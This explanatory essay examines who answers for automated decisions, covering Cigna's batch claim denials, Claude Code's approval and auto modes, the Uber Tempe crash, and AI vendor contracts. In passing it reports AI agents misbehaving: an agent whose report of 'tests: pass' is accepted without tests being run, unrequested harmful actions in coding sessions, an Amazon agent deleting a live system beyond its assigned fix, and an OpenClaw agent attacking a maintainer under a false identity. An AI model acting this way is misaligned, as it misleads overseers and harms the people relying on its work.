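Romanchuk and Bondar's argument rests on five stated assumptions: decisions can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, each decision needs formal human approval, nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole, the organisation prefers speed to depth, and authority attaches to individual decisions. They report no measurements, and they say their argument requires only that τ exists, whatever its value. They limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes have serious consequences.

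The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the idea of a sharp threshold is less convincing. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that past τ a reviewer can't preserve even partial verification. Yet a caseworker with 600 flags could check 80 properly and glance at the others, or reserve his time for the families with the most to lose. Some flags may also take only thirty seconds to disprove. A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden collapse, and in one way it is worse, since no particular day would alarm a manager. The decline wouldn't show in the records either because, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, an approval leaves the same log entry whether the reviewer read the file or only glanced at it.

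### Three hundred thousand denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have far exceeded any plausible threshold. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, a company doctor signs a denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

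Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one former doctor said it took ten seconds to do fifty.

Proper checks would have taken a lot of doctors' time. PNHP, a physicians' campaign group, republished a follow-up investigation that found Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a different kind of review, the approval of treatment in advance. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly sixty doctors working full time for the two months. Even four minutes may be too short, since Debbie Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in that time. According to Managed Healthcare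 Executive, Day also alleged that speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

ProPublica's report also indicates that Cigna gained financially from denying claims without individual review. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, the extra denials would save money only if Cigna skipped that review.

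Some of the work of checking passed to the patients. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal, so most wrong denials would have stood.

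Cigna rejects this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* states that the company automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures. According to the company, nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment, and most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. A doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers and public bodies, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

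If these figures are right, PxDx harmed fewer people than the number of denials suggests, and Cigna had a good reason to automate the payments. But the speed of the payments doesn't show whether anyone checked the denials, and Cigna did not say in its reply how long its doctors spent on them. If mismatched codes were enough to refuse payment, Cigna could have told patients that software had applied a rule. Instead, van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's signature, which implied that a doctor had considered his case.

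No court has settled whether the reviews were adequate. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them. The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed their *Joint Stipulation* in August 2026, and they had yet to argue whether the case could go ahead as a class action. A second suit over PxDx is pending in Connecticut.

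### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Cigna both built the software and set the workload. A vendor that sells software to others also decides how often the software pauses for human approval. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default setting used to require approval for every file change and command, and some developers turned the checks off.

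Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the requests. That alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the software presented for the work ahead. The comparison is imperfect, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, it suggests that the same people can be quite critical when a request comes at a natural pause and is worth reading.

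Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who might have been more careful.

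Developers had also been removing the friction themselves. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. In August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that the automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Users can switch back, and large organisations got more time to decide. But many people never change a default, so the vendor's decision can determine how much checking happens in thousands of firms.

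Anthropic has an interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted the new mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, and that the mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. If the automated check misses something, the developer may lose files, and people who have never heard of the tool may lose data. Anthropic also examined real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in the new mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

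*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, uses the phrase "procedures become prompts" to describe how such requests come about. An organisation that has to show human oversight turns the requirement into a prompt for the operator to confirm on a screen. Operators may then remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. The benefits agency did much the same when it accepted the vendor's approval screen as its human review.

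### Do more automated checks make things worse?

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests, the usual remedy for software failures, widens the gap between approving code and understanding it. Each test gives the reviewer another green tick, which is much quicker to read than the code. If he has no more time than before, he will look at more ticks and less code. After a while his colleagues stop expecting anyone to read the code and lose the habit of reading it. The ticks may also be unreliable. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program accepts an AI agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran any tests.

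The mechanism is plausible and fits Skitka's experiment, in which students with an automated aid rarely made up for its omissions but still did better overall. A reviewer can understand less while the organisation makes fewer mistakes. Romanchuk and Bondar don't deny that tests catch errors. Their claim is about whether anyone can take responsibility for the decision, not whether the decision is right.

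Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused six of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers did not know the automated check's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether seeing its approval would have made them even less careful, though they caught so few dangerous commands that they could hardly have done much worse.

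The effect of a test also depends on how the agency uses the result. Suppose it adds an automatic comparison with a second payroll record. If the result appears as another tick beside each of 600 flags, the caseworker still has 48 seconds per flag and more to read. If the comparison instead removes the 520 flags that the second record disproves, only 80 reach him, and he has six minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument applies to the first version but not to the second, which lowers G. They could fairly reply that an organisation under pressure will soon fill the spare time with more cases, but that objection concerns the managers who set the quota rather than the test.

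### When a pause does harm

Friction also causes harm, sometimes to people outside the organisation. A family waiting for its first benefit payment gains nothing from a second signature and may fall behind on the rent while the claim sits in a queue. Cigna's automatic payments spare doctors and patients such a wait. Needless requests also use up the attention that people need for the important ones. If Anthropic's testers were typical, a long run of harmless prompts makes people more likely to approve a dangerous one.

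So a month's pause delays harm when it is notice before payments stop, but causes harm when it is a review before they start. During the notice, the agency will keep paying some people who are not eligible. But if the Administrative Fairness Lab's figure for Universal Credit reviews applied here, the extra month of overpayments would go to at most 21 of every 100 people under review.

How closely someone should check also depends on the stakes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses the automatic mode for all his own code but switches back to manual review for work that touches other teams. This is a customer story that the vendor chose to publish, but the rule is sensible because he accepts more risk when he would have to fix a mistake himself than when someone else would.

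Reviewers can't easily judge whether their own checks are good. The EDPS describes a method from airport security, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The benefits agency could do the same with flags it knows are false, as long as no real claimant's money depends on the answer, and so find out whether 48 seconds is enough. Reviewing a sample of past decisions is cheaper, but the EDPS notes that it finds errors only after the harm is done and may miss errors outside the sample.

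The agency has to answer for most of this friction, because it alone sets the number of flags, the number of caseworkers and the notice period. The vendor should answer for the default settings and for a screen that shows only grounds for suspicion. It should also tell the agency how long a proper check takes, which it can measure by testing the screen with caseworkers. The caseworker answers for using the time he has, and for speaking up when it isn't enough, but only if he can do so without risking his job.

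If the agency won't pay for six minutes per flag, Romanchuk and Bondar leave it three options. It can accept fewer flags. It can make a named manager responsible for the results of the whole batch, including how many families it wrongly cuts off. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, signed denials in batches, but each denial still went out as an individual medical decision. Or the agency can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation, which would at least stop it from presenting a caseworker's click as a judgment. That last option wouldn't by itself protect the claimant's rent, so she would need the month's notice even more.

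## Why does blame fall on the last person before the harm?

The agency sets the caseworker's workload and the vendor designs his screen, but his name is on the approval. If the claimant's story reached a newspaper, the first report might well be about a careless official who stopped the wrong woman's money. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains this by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

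### Control moves and responsibility stays

In Elish's account, automation takes over much of an operator's control, but the law and the public still expect as much from the operator as before. American aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft for decades, even though an autopilot may do most of the flying. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, it can only count as the pilot's failure.

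Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after such a handover, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot gave control back to the crew. A junior pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The crew needed to lower it, but by then the angle was so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. French investigators listed poor training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

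Elish finds the same pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

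Elish accepts that operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits blamed the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. By that reasoning, the caseworker is less likely than a pilot to be blamed, because benefit errors tend to emerge slowly, through complaints and audits.

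A few selected accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested one part of it in a 2020 experiment, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. People therefore seem to blame machines less when there is also a human to blame. The experiment used only short written stories, so people may judge real crashes differently.

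### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

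| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now see Herzberg |
| About 2 | Still predicts no collision | Misses the last chance to stop in time by braking fully |
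| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second, without an alarm | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer away |

The system kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers routinely encountered such people and had trained for it.

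Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her that she needed to. If the crash was unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard even to soften the impact.

Vasquez streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

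The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together, so the conflict had been solvable.

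About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. A new tablet made it easier to record the system's mistakes, and having one person per car allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. In Skitka's study, pairs monitoring a simulated aircraft did no better than people working alone. A second employee therefore might not have spotted Herzberg sooner, but would have made it harder for the operator to stream television during the shift.

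Uber filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's footage before the crash.

Many people could therefore have made Herzberg's death less likely, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

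| Who | What they could have done | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's transport department | Review Uber's safety plan before allowing tests | Indirect: the NTSB called its oversight insufficient |
| Uber's managers | Keep the second employee and watch the footage | Plausible, but nobody tested it |
| Uber's engineers | Keep Volvo's braking on, and plan for people crossing anywhere | Simulations and a track test |
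| Herzberg | Use the crosswalk 380 feet away | Strong, though drugs may have impaired her judgment and a brick design on the median looked like a path |
| Vasquez | Watch the road | Strong: she would have had two to four seconds |

This case is closer to diffusion of responsibility, because both Vasquez and Uber could have acted differently. It was not a responsibility gap, since identifying the people who fell short doesn't require a theory of machine agency.

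### One criminal case

According to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), headlines first blamed Uber but within days blamed the driver. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who said early on that Uber would likely not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk, explained in a letter that her office had agreed only to decide on charges (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Phoenix New Times) and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen (reported by Smart Cities Dive). Eight months later, the NTSB adopted its final report, which criticised Uber's safety culture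 at length.

The case then went back to the first county, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) records that she waived a trial, so no jury decided between the conflicting accounts of what she was doing. She first told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she was not. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, her employer's messages may have distracted her, and it would be even odder to leave Uber out of the account.

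The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also given her the second employee's recording task. But she hadn't needed to use the tablet for the last 19 minutes, so that task doesn't explain why she was looking down.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reported, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

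### Clinicians and engineers

Doctors may face a similar risk with less warning. In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues argue that the usual way of using medical AI reduces a clinician to checking whether its recommendation seems sensible. If the patient is harmed, the clinician may be legally accountable for a recommendation without having understood or controlled how the system reached it. Lawton and colleagues describe how the law could work and do not count the doctors whom courts have treated this way.

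A clinician deciding whether to follow an automated recommendation can be blamed for either choice. Suppose a system recommends a drug dose that looks slightly high. If she follows it and the patient is harmed, people will ask why she didn't use her own judgment. If she lowers the dose and the patient gets worse, they will ask why she ignored the system. To choose well, she needs to know why the system recommended that dose, which only the hospital and the vendor can arrange.

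Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a required human approval can give an organisation both a legal defence and a crumple zone. They cite a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025, which an AI coding agent caused when it deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a fault as assigned. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani, who rely on secondary accounts of the incident, object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. This defends the engineer's actions during the outage well, but someone could have narrowed the permissions beforehand. Amazon also had a rule requiring two people to approve changes by human engineers, which it could have extended to the agent.

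### When the operator is at fault

Vasquez is an awkward example of a crumple zone because she knew that Uber banned phone use, and her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road. Critics can fairly say that excusing such operators would weaken the last defence against a crash. A safety driver who can always blame the engineers has less reason to watch the road, and that night in Tempe no other safeguard was going to stop the car.

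Several people can be at fault for the same harm without reducing each other's fault. Prosecutors could have charged Uber without dropping the case against Vasquez, if the law and the evidence had supported it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said that Vasquez had grown complacent after 73 successful trips on the route, and that Uber had also grown complacent when it removed the second employee because everything was going so well.

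The threat of punishment also seems to have been a weak deterrent. Uber could already dismiss drivers for using a phone while driving, yet it caught 18 of them doing so even though it checked only occasionally. After the crash, it brought back the second employee and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Those measures probably do more to keep a driver's eyes on the road than the prospect of a conviction years later.

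A fairer way to judge the last person is to ask whether they had the knowledge, the time and the power to do otherwise.

| Person | Knowledge | Time | Power | Is blame fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Misleading readings | Hours | Could have left the pumps running | Mostly not, while the readings misled them |
| Air France pilots | Basic stall recovery, but confusing warnings | About four minutes | Could lower the nose, but neither could feel what the other was doing | In part |
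| Vasquez | Knew the phone ban and the risk of people crossing | Two to four seconds, had she been watching | Could brake or steer at once | Yes, but not hers alone |
| The benefits caseworker | One line of text | Under five minutes | Could click "dismiss" | No, unless he ignored something he had time to read |

Power is the hardest of the three to judge. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. A safety driver whose mind wandered for five seconds after an uneventful hour would have a much better excuse than one who chose to stream a show. Her employer would have given her a task that few people can do well for long. Elish therefore urges regulators to ask whether the role companies give safety drivers is reasonable.

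Who gets blamed also depends on how far back an inquiry looks. The engineer at Amazon may have had no time to act once the agent began deleting, but whoever set its permissions had time before that. The same questions about knowledge, time and ability to act apply to everyone else in the chain. Uber's managers knew that drivers were using their phones, had months to respond, and could have put a second person back in the car.

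## How does responsibility fall between a vendor and the organisation that uses its system?

Uber built its own driving system and employed Vasquez to monitor it, so any inquiry beyond Vasquez led to a single company. The claimant's lawyer would find two organisations, the vendor and the agency, and a contract between them that the claimant has never seen.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) restates them, and all four could arise in the claimant's case.

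| Barrier | How it works | In the claimant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The problem that Thompson found in government | The vendor's engineers, the agency's managers and the caseworker each point to the others |
| Bugs | People treat the harm as an unintended technical error | The vendor calls the false match a glitch of the kind all software has |
| The computer as scapegoat | People redirect the blame to a convenient target | The agency tells her that the system flagged her |
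| Ownership without liability | A firm takes the benefits of a system and disclaims responsibility for its harms | The vendor sells the rule and keeps it secret, but its contract excludes liability for errors |

The second and third barriers often work together. The agency blames the software, and the vendor replies that a bug is nobody's fault. But calling the error a bug doesn't excuse whoever chose to match people on name and date of birth, or whoever decided how much testing was enough.

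Nguyen and colleagues think better standards and audits can remove some barriers to accountability but not all. Under the definition they use, accountability requires someone who can explain their conduct to a forum such as a court or regulator, submit to its judgment and face consequences. Software can't do these things, because nobody can sue or punish it. If an arrangement contains no person or firm that can do them, accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". Their example is OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks by itself. One such agent publicly attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

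The claim is weaker than it sounds, since Nguyen and colleagues accept that people can change the arrangement, for example by requiring operators to identify themselves. They also offer 20 diagnostic questions, drawn from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. But they chose OpenClaw partly because of the incident, so this result can't show how the questions would work on an ordinary product. In the claimant's case, both organisations have an address and a legal department, but she has difficulty getting either to accept its part of the responsibility.

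### Knowledge split between firms

The vendor may not have built the whole system either. It might have licensed a language model from one company to write the one-line reasons, bought payroll data from another, and rented computers from a third. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for such links, starting from 36 large model developers, and found about 9,700 organisations. That number includes investors, universities and regulators, so no single product depends on anywhere near that many. The search also left out private deals, which a lawyer would often need to know about. Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility and liability become fragmented when many organisations build a system together, and cite an earlier interview study by Widder and Nafus on where responsibility falls in such chains.

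Part of the fragmentation is that each firm knows different things about the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2023 paper by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh to describe a chain of firms that depend on one another and exchange data. The developer of a model knows its limits and how it tends to fail, but not what customers will do with it. The firms that adapt it for a particular task are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses it knows the most about how it is used but may know nothing about its limits.

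Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may be unaware of a risk in a system it uses. The vendor may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. It might not disclose, for example, that its rule confuses people with common names. The vendor may not know about the risk either. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts that no single firm designed.

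The last of these is the hardest to guard against. Suppose the vendor's rule compares names, dates of birth and postcodes, and treats a blank postcode as a match to avoid missing fraud. The payroll data supplier leaves the postcode blank for anyone who has moved recently, because the old one would be wrong. Each choice is defensible and would pass that firm's own tests, but together they make the system much more likely to confuse two women if one of them has just moved house. Someone has to test the parts together on the agency's own files, and the contract should specify who is responsible for doing so.

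After an update, the system the agency is using may no longer be the one it tested. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts* explains that older software came in numbered versions, which customers could adopt or decline. Vendors often change AI models continuously, through retraining, tuning and new infrastructure, so contracts written for annual releases don't fit them well. The vendor and customer have to agree which changes are "material" enough for the vendor to report. If the vendor retrains its scoring model in June, the agency's test results from March and the caseworker's sense of which flags are usually wrong may no longer apply.

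It can also be difficult to trace a mistake to its source. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, so nobody can tell from the output alone where a fault began. The caseworker would see the words "undeclared earnings" whether the error lay in the payroll data, the matching rule or the language model.

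Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible to its regulator, but would also have regulators hold suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research and, as a large supplier of AI, would presumably be subject to such a rule. The proposal suits the postcode example because it doesn't require anyone to single out one responsible party. It is harder to apply when one party knew about a risk and another could have prevented it. In that case, the vendor's duty would be to tell the agency, which would take little effort.

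### What the contract moves

Contracts often divide responsibility differently. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, are typical of the standard contracts that businesses accept when they start using a model. Suppose the benefits agency itself signed up and used Anthropic's model to write the one-line reasons.

| Subject | What the two sides agree | What it would mean for the agency |
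|---|---|---|
| Checking | The customer judges whether outputs suit its purpose, and where human review is appropriate | It has to design the checkpoint |
| Accuracy | Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate | A wrong reason is not in itself a breach of contract |
| Claims by outsiders | Anthropic covers claims that proper paid use of the service infringes intellectual property; the customer covers claims related to its own data or to forbidden uses | It gets no cover for wrongly stopped payments, and may have to defend Anthropic if a claimant sues over data from her file |
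| Amount | Neither side owes the other more than the last twelve months' fees, or anything for indirect losses, apart from the cover for outsiders' claims | It can recover very little of what an error costs it |

An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against another party. The vendor and the organisation using its system each give one here, with exceptions that include the other side's own fraud or lawbreaking. The two indemnities cover different risks, and a benefits agency is much more likely to face a complaint about somebody's rent than about copyright.

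The cap matters most when one fault affects many people. If a fault in the model leads the agency to wrongly stop payments to 500 families, and each loses £900, their losses total £450,000. If the agency pays £60,000 a year in fees, it could recover at most that amount from its supplier, or about 13 per cent of the losses. It might recover nothing, since the supplier could argue that money owed to third parties is an indirect loss. The limit applies even if the supplier knew that such losses were possible, though only as far as the law allows.

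Suppliers have a reasonable case for terms like these. According to Mondaq's article, they want to avoid responsibility for risks they can't see or control, such as how a customer words its instructions or whether anyone checks the results. A company that sells the same model to a benefits office and a greetings-card firm can't easily price the harm each might do. Asking the agency to decide where human review belongs is also sensible, because only the agency knows that a flag can stop a family's income. The argument is much weaker for a fault that only the supplier could have found, but a fee-based cap on liability treats both kinds of risk the same way.

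Negotiated contracts may not help as much as a buyer hopes. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that in the United Kingdom, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a duty of reasonable care and skill to such contracts, but suppliers often replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both standards concern how the supplier developed the system, so a supplier can meet them even if the system gets a particular case wrong. Suppliers are also usually unwilling to guarantee accuracy. In the freak mix-up, the vendor would probably have met its contractual obligations, and the agency would bear the whole cost.

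Meta went further in the commercial terms it scheduled for 30 October 2026. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause that makes business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features and any resulting content. Under separate terms, a business that uses Meta's AI agents to answer customers must indemnify Meta against claims arising from that use. So if an agent on WhatsApp misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop may have to answer its customer and also pay Meta's lawyers. A business accepts the commercial terms by continuing to use Meta's products, and can opt out only of the arbitration clause.

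Some advertisers object to being held responsible for content they never chose. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reports complaints from agencies that Meta's advertising tools add links, translations and AI-generated images to ads when the agencies haven't opted in. One agency, Exverus, pulled live ads. If the complaints are accurate, the usual defence of clauses that make the customer responsible fails, because the supplier made the edit and the customer had no chance to review it. An advertiser who switched the feature on and ignored the preview would have a much weaker complaint.

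An agency also needs more than money from its vendor. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A liability cap limits only compensation. An agency that negotiates the cap but neglects the other three could end up with the right to sue for £60,000 but no right to a corrected matching rule.

### The person who signed nothing

The words "solely responsible" in the vendor's contract with the agency divide responsibility only between those two parties. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the claimant did not agree to this one. The clause can't take away any legal claim she has against the vendor. It can only determine whether the vendor or the agency ends up paying. For example, if a court orders the vendor to pay her £1,200 and the agency has promised to indemnify the vendor, the vendor pays her and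 the agency reimburses the vendor.

Being outside the contract also has disadvantages for her. She can't enforce the vendor's promises to the agency about testing or accuracy just by showing that it broke them. She needs a legal basis of her own, such as negligence, and the vendor may reply that it owed no duty of care to someone it had never dealt with. If a contract leaves the whole cost with a small business that can't pay, the person harmed may win her case but receive no compensation.

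The deployer is therefore usually the easier target. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had said. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after purchase.

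According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was essentially a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. This used the chatbot as a scapegoat in almost exactly Nissenbaum's sense. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to give customers accurate information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site.

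The ruling has limited reach. A provincial tribunal can't bind courts in other countries, although Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. Moffatt had also relied on a false statement from the airline. The benefits claimant had no such statement to rely on, because nobody told her anything until her money had stopped, so her lawyer would need different legal grounds. Still, the agency would be unwise to defend itself by saying that the system flagged her. It also couldn't expect much help from the fact that another database held the correct payroll record while its caseworker read the wrong one.

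In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing Workday, claiming that its software, which employers use in hiring, discriminated against him. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI hiring tools can be liable as the employers' "agent", meaning someone who acts on their behalf. The agent in this theory is Workday the company. Companies also call their software "agents", but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as merely an instrument of the person using it.

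In November 2026 Dickinson Wright still cited the case for that ruling, which lets the claim go forward without deciding whether Workday discriminated against anyone. If the theory succeeds, a hiring vendor's contracts with employers won't protect it from lawsuits by applicants. The employers might also be liable, since a person who acts through an agent can often be liable too.

The same reasoning might apply to the benefits vendor, depending on how much of the decision the agency handed over. If the software stopped payments by itself, the vendor would look much like someone acting for the agency. If a caseworker had to approve each stop, the vendor could argue that it only supplied a tool and that the agency made the decision. The caseworker's approval might therefore protect the vendor as well as the agency, even if he had no real chance to check the flag. To determine who had actually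 decided, a court would have to look at how often caseworkers rejected flags and how much time they had to check them.

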